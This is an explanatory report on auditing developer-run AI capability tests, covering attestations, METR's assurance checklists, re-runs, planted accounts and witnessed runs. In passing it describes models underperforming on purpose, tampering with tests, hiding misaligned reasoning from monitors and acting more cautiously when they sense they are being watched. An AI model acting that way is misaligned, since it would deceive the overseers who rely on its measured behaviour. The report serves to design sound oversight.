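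An auditor who writes the test has more control over the questions than the academics had, but the developer can still refuse parts of it. The developer might rule out the run with filters off, or agree to a chemistry test this year and put off the biology test until next year. The auditor should publish each refusal with the developer's reason, because the totals would not show it. It would also help to ask for a catalogue of the settings and records that exist, since the academics' trouble over network data began when they requested one particular kind.

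The promise that Meta could not block publication is worth copying, but the first papers gave the company little reason to break it. An auditor should assume that a developer will be less willing to see a report of 12 exceedances published. The two sides should therefore agree on a publication date for every result before the run, so that a favourable result cannot appear a year ahead of an unfavourable one.

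## What the developer should sign

The totals on the report form can't show whether the list of 200,000 instances was complete, or whether anyone added a filter in the week of the test. The auditor has to get these facts from people at the developer who know them. An attestation is a written record of their answers, with a name and a date.

Without a signed statement, it may be impossible to hold anybody responsible for a false claim. Suppose an engineer mentions in a call that the list covers every customer, meaning every paying customer, and the auditor takes this to include free accounts. When 50,000 accounts turn out to be missing, the two sides remember the call differently. A signed statement settles who claimed what, and if the claim was false, it gives a regulator or a party to the contract something to act on.

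Signing also prompts a check, since a manager who has to sign for the list will probably ask how the engineers know it is complete. But a developer willing to falsify results will also be willing to sign for them, so a signature does little to separate honest companies from dishonest ones until somebody checks the results. An auditor learns more from a refusal. If a developer signs everything except the statement that it reported every run, the auditor knows to look for unreported runs.

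### The rule from financial auditing

Company auditors have collected signed statements from management for decades. Under ISA 580, the international standard on written representations, the auditor must ask management to confirm in writing that it has recorded all transactions and given the auditor all the relevant information. The standard treats these statements as necessary evidence, but never as sufficient on their own for the matters they cover. If a finance director signs a letter stating that a warehouse holds 10,000 machines, the auditor still has to count machines. If management refuses to confirm that its records and disclosures to the auditor are complete, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

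Under the rule, the auditor of a developer-run test should pair each signed claim with at least one check that does not depend on the signer. Customers can test the claim that the list is complete by looking up their own codes. The auditor can use the 20 base-model controls to test the claim that the developer used the right settings.

How much evidence the auditor needs depends on the kind of conclusion it wants to publish. Two more international standards, ISAE 3000 for assurance work outside financial accounts and ISRS 4400 for agreed-upon procedures, distinguish three kinds.

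| Kind of work | What the auditor may conclude | What it would take in a developer-run test |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the developer's report is correct" | Strong evidence for every important fact, much of it from outside the developer |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the report is wrong" | The attestation, plus checks of the list, the logs and some of the runs |
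| Agreed-upon procedures | "We did the following and found the following" | Only the checks that the auditor carried out |

An auditor who receives only totals and a signature from the developer could honestly offer a report on agreed-upon procedures. In the invented example, the auditor might report that the hash of the list matched the published one, that repeating the draw gave the same 300 codes, and that the controls averaged 39.6%, against 40% in the auditor's own runs. The report would give these facts about the auditor's own work, but readers would have to judge for themselves whether fewer than 1% of instances exceed 55%.

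Limited assurance seems possible if the auditor can also inspect logs, interview staff and have some tests re-run. Reasonable assurance is probably not possible for now. Company auditors reach reasonable assurance partly by asking outsiders, such as the company's bank, to confirm figures. In a developer-run test, customers can confirm that they are on the list, but no outsider can confirm what happened on the developer's servers.

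### METR's assurance checklists

AI evaluators have begun to collect statements from developers in a similar way. The best-documented examples come from METR. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a new "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered. The answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. METR left details and specific language of the checklist out of its public report, so outsiders could not judge the wording. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a forum comment that none of the omissions affected the conclusions.

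METR published more in November 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It listed the assumptions it needed to make beside what OpenAI had told it about them. The table paraphrases four of the five pairs. In the fifth, OpenAI supplied confidential information about METR's forecast of future models.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted, as METR summarised it |
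|---|---|
| Training had not taught the model to hide relevant information | Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | Its measured abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to expect its reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR would assume |
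| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | No known evidence directly contradicted METR's core results, and OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy opportunities for sabotage at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight |

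METR noted that it had not independently verified these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. The layout lets a reader work out what would follow if one were false. For example, METR searched 81 transcripts of the model's written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose, and found none. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, that search would lose most of its value.

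METR sent the checklist on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts on 10 November. It learned which version of the model was final on 11 November, and on 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that version's results. Nothing suggests that the answers were wrong, but they arrived before METR knew either of these things. One assertion, in METR's summary, also refers to the reasoning of GPT-5 rather than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That may be a slip, but in a signed statement that assertion would not cover the model being tested.

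### What follow-up questions turned up

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the argument with access to unpublished material. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reprints the full checklist that Anthropic had to answer, but not the answers. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each of ten main assumptions and briefly explain why. One was that the model had undergone no training aimed at silently reducing a relevant capability, "or which would predictably silently reduce" one. Another was that Anthropic had withheld nothing that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

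METR then asked for more detail in five areas. One was Anthropic's answer that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone reading that reasoning. Anthropic investigated and found that there had been an internal miscommunication and that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report, and METR cited the training pressure in one of its main disagreements with the final version.

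The first answer appears to have been an honest mistake, and a form with boxes to tick would have left it uncorrected. METR could not directly verify some of the other answers, including Anthropic's estimates of the growth in computing power between models, although Anthropic explained how it had made them.

METR also used Anthropic's staff to check the company's answers. It asked the company to let employees read the answers given on their behalf, and it received permission to interview people who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, but the method takes little effort and would suit a developer-run test. An auditor could ask the engineer who copied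 the snapshots to describe how they did it before showing them the statement their manager had signed.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, followed in March. This time METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and the answers changed its findings in both directions. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them, but that it had done a basic human review of that 4%, which largely reassured METR. In the invented example, 4% of the sample would be 12 instances. If all 12 were exceedances, the rate would be four times the claimed limit.

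The same review criticised an accurate statement by Anthropic for leaving out how the company had arrived at it. The statement was that 0 of 16 surveyed staff believed the model could, within three months, be made into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Three had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, though it could not tell how much. A developer would be doing the same in a capability test if it reported that no instance out of 300 had exceeded the 55% threshold, when five had exceeded it on the first run and passed on a second.

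### From one-off checklists to a standing questionnaire

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose before METR wrote the public report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists some of the evidence behind the public report, including statements that the companies "did not intentionally train AI reasoning to look legible." That wording doesn't rule out unintentional training. Anthropic's earlier incorrect answer about training pressure was also unintentional, and resulted from a misunderstanding.

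Some of the answers have since been reused. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied updated answers to key claims from the questionnaire. METR did not consider its own measurement robust, so it relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. METR also listed answers from its March review of Anthropic among the evidence for a review published in May. Reusing answers saves work, but an answer can go out of date without anyone noticing, so each one needs a date and the version of the system it describes.

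METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, covering August to October 2026, and a proposal for how developers could work with METR to produce evidence for the public. METR's *Updates* records reviews in October and November of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It also describes two projects in which METR staff went beyond collecting statements and spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, inside OpenAI. Both projects found new vulnerabilities, which a questionnaire would have revealed only if the companies had already known about them.

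### Who controls publication

A developer that signs a statement may still control whether it is published. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions. METR still told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In the March 2026 review, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, but it let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable.

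The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report received the public text a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Any of them could withdraw without announcement until it had approved the use of its information. They could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR noted redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced these decisions.

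For a developer-run test, the right to withdraw silently would be the most damaging of these terms. A developer could run the test, find 12 exceedances and withdraw, and the public would hear only about the tests that went well. The auditor should therefore announce the test before the draw, as METR could in March. Redactions are easier to accept. Anthropic marked each of its redactions in the 2025 report where it occurred, and METR confirmed this publicly. An attestation could likewise show where the developer has withheld a figure, such as the number of fine-tuned instances, and the auditor could state whether it had seen that figure.

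### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale in January 2026 that tells readers how much an audit depends on the company's word. It has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for the most capable AI systems generally. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system.
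- **AAL-2** involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any materially significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

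A developer-run test with a signed attestation and no other checks would sit at the bottom of AAL-1 at best. In most current evaluations, outsiders at least send the queries themselves, but here the developer would send them. Interviews, access to logs and re-runs would move the test towards AAL-2, though a single capability test cannot supply the company-wide assessment that AAL-2 requires. Going further would require technical proof of what ran on the developer's computers, because signatures cannot rule out deception by the people who sign.

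### A model attestation

The text below is for the invented example, and its dates and names are also invented. Each of its eight clauses is followed by the reason for its wording.

> The list whose hash we published on 1 September contains all 200,000 instances that had stored memory and handled at least 20 requests in the 30 days to 31 August. It marks every instance that a contract or an objection barred from testing. We compared the list with our billing records and storage logs, and Annex A gives the count from each of the three.

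The clause repeats the definition from the test specification so that the developer cannot later say it understood "instance" differently. The counts are there because an honest person can sign for a faulty list, as Facebook's staff might well have done.

> Each hash in the list belongs to a complete copy of an instance as it stood on 31 August, including its notes, search index, documents and any fine-tuned weights. Nobody changed or deleted any part of an instance before then because of this test.

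Only a statement can cover the days before the developer published the hashes, when it could have trimmed the largest memories.

> We ran version 3 of the specification on the 300 snapshots that the seed selected and on 20 controls, once with safety filters on and once with them off. The customers' clones and the controls used the model version and serving settings that customers had on 31 August.

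"The model" would not be enough. Developers often run several versions at once, and a cheaper one might score lower.

> The report form accounts for every run that we started with the auditor's items, including trial runs, crashes and repeats.

A developer that tested 320 instances and discarded 20 could not truthfully sign this clause, though it could truthfully state that it had returned the results of all 300 completed tests.

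> Annex B lists every departure from the specification, however small, and every change to the model, filters, memory system or serving settings since 1 June. We will send a list of later changes on 1 December.

The developer has to list every departure, because the auditor decides which ones matter. If there were none, the developer should write "none" in the annex, because a blank page could mean that nobody filled it in. The dated list of changes would have revealed emergency measures like those Meta took around the 2020 election.

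> Apart from what the specification requires, we did nothing that lowered, or would predictably lower, the tested instances' scores. Nobody used the auditor's items to train a model, adjust a filter or choose between settings.

The first sentence borrows from METR's checklist, which covered predictable effects as well as deliberate ones. A developer would have to disclose a filter that it knew would block half the test items, even if it added the filter for some other reason. This clause is the hardest to check from outside, and it depends on people in many teams.

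> I am the vice-president responsible for the teams that ran this test. The five people named in Annex C did the work, and each has signed for their part. Every employee can read this statement and report an error to the auditor in confidence.

An executive and the engineer who copied the search indexes should both sign the statement, because the executive can commit the company but rarely knows who did the copying. A signature from the communications department would be nearly worthless, since nobody there would know whether the statement was true. The statement's final sentence extends METR's request that Anthropic's staff be able to read the answers. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks.

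> If we learn within three years that any part of this statement is wrong or incomplete, we will tell the auditor within five working days, whether or not we think the error affects the result.

Academics had used Facebook's data for two years before the error came to light, so a one-year duty to report errors would have been too short. The developer should report an error before deciding whether it matters, because that analysis could take months. The duty will outlast the snapshots, so some corrections will arrive too late for a re-run, but the auditor can still withdraw the finding.

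### Wordings that let too much through

A developer's lawyers will usually propose softer language. The table gives some typical phrases, again for the invented example.

| Weak wording | What could have happened anyway | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "To the best of our knowledge, the list is complete" | Nobody compared it with other records | "We compared it with billing records, and Annex A gives both counts" |
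| "The run was materially consistent with the specification" | A tighter memory limit lowered every score by 6 points | "Annex B lists every departure" |
| "We tested a representative sample" | Staff chose the 300 instances | "We tested the 300 codes that the seed selected" |
| "No valid result exceeded 55%" | Someone classed the exceedances as invalid | "The form accounts for every run that we started" |
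| "We did not intentionally lower any score" | A filter added for another purpose blocked half the items | "We did nothing that lowered, or would predictably lower, the scores" |

"Materially consistent" is probably the most harmful of these, because it sounds precise but lets the developer decide what is material. The hardware effect in Anthropic's coding tests was 6 points. A drop of that size would cut the chance of catching an instance with a true score of 60% from about 82% to about 38%, yet an engineer might well consider a memory limit too minor to mention.

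Some of OpenAI's assertions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max have similar gaps, at least in METR's summary. The assertion of "no known evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results" does not cover evidence that nobody had looked for, evidence that contradicted the results indirectly, or anything about the other results. Techniques "known to drastically improve performance" would not include one that adds 9 points, which could take an instance from 47% to 56%. METR wanted a general picture of one model's abilities, so these qualifiers may have done little harm. They would do more harm when a claim depends on which side of a threshold single instances fall on.

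The lawyers are right that no executive can be certain that none of several thousand employees treated the test differently. An executive who has to swear to it may refuse, or may sign without reading. ISA 580 lets auditors accept the wording "to the best of our knowledge and belief" if the people signing have the right responsibilities and knowledge. The same wording would be reasonable for the clause on special treatment, as long as the signatory names the people they asked. It should not apply to counts, hashes and lists of runs, which the developer can check before anyone signs.

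## Re-running, witnessing and other spot checks

Each clause of the model attestation needs a check that does not depend on the person who signed it. The table lists six kinds of check, from weakest to strongest. The costs are guesses for the invented example.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost | Customer data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks on the totals | Slips, dropped runs, careless fraud | Well-made false figures | A day's work | None beyond the totals |
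| Redacted logs | Wrong settings, unreported runs | Forged logs, anything outside the harness | One analyst for a week or two | Times, sizes and scores |
| Planted instances | Accounts missing from the list, unread memory, hidden exceedances | Cheating by a developer that can recognise the plants | Months of preparation | None |
| Re-running 30 of the 300 | Widespread alteration, unstable set-ups | Most single alterations | About $6,000 in computing | Scores by code |
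| Witnessed run | Swapped snapshots, changed settings | Whatever happens on servers out of sight | Two people for a week | Text that appears on screen |
| Auditor's staff inside the developer | Incomplete lists, undisclosed filters | Whatever staff conceal or the contract puts off limits | Several people for months | Potentially a lot |

### Totals and logs

The figures on the report form must be consistent with the 30,000 tasks in each full run. If the average score is 41.3%, for example, the instances must have solved 12,390 tasks between them. The spread of scores is harder to fake than the average. Of 300 instances no better than the base model, about 19 should score above 47% by luck. If none did, that would suggest that someone had lowered the top scores or made up all the scores. The 20 controls show roughly how much spread to expect. But a program could generate 300 realistic scores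 in seconds, so these checks mainly catch mistakes and careless fraud.

The harness logs one line per task, or 60,000 lines for the customers' clones and 4,000 for the controls. The developer can replace any customer text with its length and leave the time, model version, settings and outcome readable. If the developer tested 320 instances and left out 20, each run's log would have a gap of 2,000 lines, unless someone renumbered the rest. The logged times should also show that a heavy instance that loads fifty pages of old letters takes longer to start answering than an empty control. If they don't, the harness is probably not reading the instance's memory. However, the developer's computers write the log, and a filter outside the harness would leave no trace in it.

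Large volumes of free text are harder to check. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright. An ordinary program can check 64,000 uniform log lines, but someone should still read the engineers' notes on crashes and repeats.

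### Planted instances

A planted instance is an account that the auditor secretly opens as a customer and fills with notes chosen to raise the assistant's score to about 70%. The auditor measures that score on items that are not in the test. If the account is missing from the developer's list, the list is incomplete. If the developer tests the account and reports a score near 40%, either the harness did not read the memory or someone changed the result.

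One account has only a 0.15% chance of selection, so the auditor has to add its plants to the sample without the developer being able to tell which they are:

1. Before the draw, the auditor publishes a hash commitment to a secret number.
2. Public dice produce a second number, and the seed combines the two.
3. The auditor, who alone can calculate the draw, sends the developer 310 codes in mixed order. Ten of them are plants.
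4. Once the developer has committed to its results, the auditor reveals the secret number. Anyone can then confirm that the other 300 codes came from the draw.

Plants make it much riskier to hide a single exceedance. Suppose one of the 300 real instances is an exceedance and all ten plants score above 55%, as each 70% instance will about 99.9% of the time. The developer sees 11 exceedances. If it reports none, the auditor knows the report is false. If it hides one at random, it has a 1 in 11 chance of picking the real one, so the auditor has a 91% chance of catching it. With *k* plants, the chance of catching it is *k*/(*k* + 1).

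This works only if the planted accounts look like real customers' accounts. A two-week-old account with one user and notes on a single subject would stand out. If the developer could recognise five of the ten, the chance of catching it would fall to 83%, and if it could recognise them all, the plants would be useless. The auditor could open accounts months early and use them for ordinary work, or ask real customers to lend theirs. Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder, because notes that improve an assistant's score on cyberattacks are themselves hazardous and might lead the developer to close the account for misuse. The developer should agree in advance that plants may exist, since its terms of service probably forbid accounts under false names.

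### Re-running a random part

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes re-running tests, which it calls replication testing. Assessors sometimes repeat a whole set of tests, but more often repeat only those whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The Forum reports that replication often uncovers errors in the original set-up, sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, and biased scoring. The Forum gives no figures, and its members are the developers under test, but these are the faults one would expect.

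The developer must commit to its results before it learns which ones the auditor will re-run. It should also give the auditor, in confidence, all 300 scores listed by code. Otherwise it could keep an accurate list of scores and report a false total. The auditor can then count the exceedances itself, so the developer can hide one only by altering that instance's score.

Suppose the developer has altered *m* of *N* results and the auditor re-runs *n* of them at random. The chance that the re-run misses the first altered result is (*N* − *n*)/*N*. If it misses that one, *N* − 1 results remain, and the chance that it misses the second as well is (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Continuing in this way, the chance of catching at least one is:

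1 − (*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *m* + 1)/(*N* − *m* + 1)

If the auditor re-runs 30 of 300 tests and 15 results were altered, the chance of missing all 15 is 270/300 × 269/299 × … × 256/286, or 0.198, so the auditor catches at least one about 80% of the time. If only one result was altered, the chance of missing it is 270/300, so the auditor catches it 10% of the time.

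| Altered results | 30 re-runs | 60 re-runs | 150 re-runs | Re-runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 285 |
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 88% | 189 |
| 15 | 80% | 97% | over 99.9% | 54 |

These figures hold only if a re-run always exposes an altered result. That cannot be true if the developer's engineers do the re-run alone, since anyone who altered a score once can alter it again. So someone from the auditor has to start the re-run or watch it.

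### Why one hidden exceedance is hard to catch

Random re-runs are good at catching large frauds. If 15 of the 300 instances were exceedances, the developer would have to alter 15 scores to hide them, and each alteration would raise the risk of discovery. But the example claim can depend on a single score, because one exceedance among the 300 would lift the upper bound above 1%. A developer could hide that exceedance by altering one score, and 30 random re-runs would miss the alteration nine times out of ten. A large penalty might still deter a developer at those odds.

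The auditor can improve the odds by choosing which instances to re-run. About 30 of the 300 randomly drawn instances belong to the heavy group. If nine out of ten exceedances are heavy instances, re-running all 30 would catch a single hidden exceedance 90% of the time and take the same amount of work as 30 random re-runs.

Instances that crashed, had tasks repeated, or scored between 48% and 55% are also promising targets. A developer that expects the auditor to check scores just below the limit will report a 58% as 41% rather than 54%, so the auditor should keep part of the selection random. Re-running all 30 heavy instances and 27 of the 270 light ones would always catch a hidden score over the limit in the heavy group and would catch one in the light group 10% of the time, again assuming that a re-run always exposes an alteration.

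### How far a re-run may differ

AI models choose their words partly at random, so an honest re-run will rarely give exactly the same score. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero would reduce the variation but not remove it, and customers' assistants do not normally run at that setting. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication may require a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to obtain. The developer therefore has to keep the tested version running until the auditor has finished.

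At a 40% success rate, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 6.9 points, √2 times the 4.9 points for a single run. The table gives a tolerance for each comparison that only 5% of honest audits with 30 re-run instances would exceed by chance.

| Comparison | Standard deviation of the gap | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| One instance: reported run against one re-run | 6.9 points | 20 points |
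| One instance: reported run against the average of five re-runs | 5.4 points | 16 points |
| Averages over all 30 instances | 1.3 points | 2 points |
| Auditor's scoring of the saved answers against the developer's | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance for a single instance is large because the auditor is making 30 comparisons. With a tolerance of 14 points, honest re-runs would produce at least one false alarm in about half of audits. The table probably overstates the variation in real tests, because most instances solve some tasks every time and others never. The auditor can measure the true variation by running the base model repeatedly, and should set the tolerance before seeing any results.

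A tolerance of 20 points is too wide to be much use near a threshold. Suppose an instance solves 50 of 100 tasks 95% of the time, another 29 half the time and the remaining 21 never, so it scores about 62%. If someone changes 12 of its correct answers to wrong ones, the developer reports 50%. A re-run that scores 62% would differ by only 12 points, so the check would miss the change.

Comparing individual tasks is a better test. Five re-runs would show roughly which tasks the instance solves almost every time. An honest report would have two or three failures among those 50 tasks, while the altered report would have about 12. To avoid this, the cheat would need extra runs to find out which tasks the instance solves only sometimes, and those runs might show up in the logs. Five re-runs of 30 instances would cost about $30,000, half the assumed cost of the original test.

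Re-scoring takes much less work. Since the tasks have short answers that a program can check, the developer can hand over all 300 files of final answers and the auditor can score them itself. The developer would have to explain any difference from the reported scores. This would expose false scoring but not falsified answers.

A re-run can also produce a new exceedance when nobody has cheated. An instance with a true score of 58% might score 54% the first time and 60% the second. The specification should send such an instance to the longer test with new items, like any other instance that scores above 47%.

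### Watching a run

In a witnessed run, the auditor's staff watch the developer's engineers carry out the test, ideally in the same room. They can check that the snapshot's hash matches the published one, that the settings file matches the specification, and that nobody stops a run early. Watching all 300 instances would be expensive, so it is more practical to witness the re-runs. The auditor announces the 30 codes on the day, which leaves the developer no time to prepare special copies.

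A witnessed re-run also checks the unwitnessed runs. If the developer used lower-precision weights for the original test, it must either use them again in front of the witnesses or accept a gap between the two averages. Across 30 instances, any gap over 2 points would be suspicious.

Witnesses don't need to read customers' files. The screen can show task numbers and outcomes without the text, although an engineer investigating a crash may need to open a transcript. Witnesses can't see which computer answers. The harness sends its requests to servers that may be in another building, and a filter or a different model there could change the answers without anything unusual appearing on the screen. Cryptographic evidence may eventually help with this.

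### How the US checks car emissions

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies on carmakers to test their own cars. Before a model goes on sale, the maker runs it on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, and reports its exhaust emissions. The EPA repeats roughly 15% to 20% of these tests at its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

Makers must also test cars that customers have been driving, under rules that the EPA adopted in 1999. They borrow privately owned cars from each group of similar models, some with at least 10,000 miles and others with at least 50,000. For most groups, they test two to six cars at each mileage level. If the cars average at least 1.3 times the limit for a pollutant, and at least half of them fail, the maker has to test ten or more. Those results can lead to a recall. The EPA also borrows some customers' cars and tests them itself.

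These emissions tests on owners' cars closely resemble a developer's tests on AI systems that customers have adapted. Each car has changed since it left the factory, the maker does most of the testing, and the regulator repeats part of it. Even so, Volkswagen diesels with software that recognised the test passed from the 2009 model year until 2015.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, discovered the problem while studying American diesel cars, which it expected to be clean and wanted to use as an example for Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, taking one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed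 within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers at California's air-quality laboratory.

The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, then recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update that did little to help. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators withheld approval of its 2016 diesels. The EPA then told carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, and refused to say which.

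Repeating more of the official tests would not have exposed Volkswagen, because the software would have recognised every repeat. A developer-run test has the same weakness. If a filter recognises the auditor's 100 tasks, an instance will score just as low in a witnessed re-run as in the original. The auditor needs at least one measurement under other conditions, for example by using a planted account to ask new questions through the ordinary product during normal work.

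A model may recognise a test even without the developer's help. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The written reasoning of some older models showed that they had recognised the person. Newer models' reasoning no longer shows this, so the behaviour is harder to spot. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample how models behave when they do not detect that they are being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's head, objects that sampling random interactions does not help anticipate new problems. His objection matters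 less for a claim about how customers' instances behave now.

The engineers in West Virginia could get a Volkswagen without Volkswagen's permission, but nobody can take an adapted instance off the developer's servers. The nearest equivalent is for customers to let the auditor test their live instances through their own logins. If 20 customers agreed and their codes went into the sample as plants, the auditor could compare each live score with the score the developer reported for the same instance. The volunteers wouldn't need to be representative, because the auditor would compare each instance only with its own clone. The average gap between the live and reported scores should have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The live test should come after the snapshot, with memory-saving switched off so that the tasks don't end up in the customer's notes.

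Cars of one model are also nearly identical when they leave the factory, so a design fault will probably show up in a handful of them. Customers' adapted systems differ from each other far more. The EPA also has legal power to keep a car off the market, which no outside auditor of AI systems has.

### How electrical manufacturers earn lighter checks

IECEE, the International Electrotechnical Commission's certification system for electrical equipment, lets manufacturers use their own laboratories for safety tests. This arrangement has four stages, which differ in how closely an independent laboratory is involved.

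| Stage | Who runs the tests | What the independent laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The independent laboratory's staff, on the manufacturer's equipment | Runs them all |
| 2 | The manufacturer's staff | Witnesses the tests |
| 3 | The manufacturer's staff | Supervises, watches some tests and reviews the records |
| 4 | The manufacturer's staff | Supervises more lightly, after a thorough assessment of the manufacturer's laboratory |

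An independent body issues the certificate at every stage. A manufacturer can reach the later stages only if assessors have found its equipment, staff and procedures good enough, and the assessors return regularly to check.

A developer that runs an auditor's test alone and sends back totals has more freedom than a stage 4 manufacturer, without any assessment to justify it. A better arrangement would start at the equivalent of stage 2, with the auditor's staff witnessing 30 re-runs in the first audit. If the results agreed with the reports for two or three rounds, the auditor could witness ten. After an unexplained gap, the auditor would return to witnessing 30. Unlike random checks at a fixed rate, this would also reward an honest developer with lower costs.

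Starting at stage 1 would be harder with a customer's AI system than with a toaster. A visiting engineer can take a toaster apart without seeing anyone's private files, but an auditor's engineer who ran the test on a customer's instance could read what the customer had stored. The independent laboratory can also buy another toaster if it has doubts. Electrical safety standards change slowly enough that an assessment of a laboratory can remain valid for a year or more, while an AI developer might replace its test software and servers several times in that period.

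### Auditors working inside the developer

Auditors working in the developer's offices could look for problems that nobody thought to report, which the other checks do not allow. In the invented example, they could count accounts in the storage system, read the program that compiled the list, and ask an engineer which filters were running in the week of the test. If 50,000 accounts were missing from the list, they would have a good chance of noticing.

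This kind of access became a public commitment in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have:

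- independence from the companies, with no payment that depends on the findings
- several organisations with different expertise at each company
- freedom to publish methods, findings and terms of access, subject to time-limited redaction
- protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
- the access of a highly privileged employee, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

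Apollo Research published two posts at the end of the month. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, as much as on the model. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. It warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if nobody acts on their findings.

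OpenAI set out its terms for third-party evaluation on 22 September. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists four areas for outsiders to assess: safety cases, critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents of misalignment. OpenAI's principles include an agreed scope, transparent methods, independent and competent evaluators, and access in proportion to the task, within legal, security and intellectual property limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that the company also wants time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is reasonable for a security hole, but for a count of exceedances it could let the developer change the instances before outsiders knew about them. The auditor should therefore keep the original snapshots as the basis for its finding.

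### What the companies have granted

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

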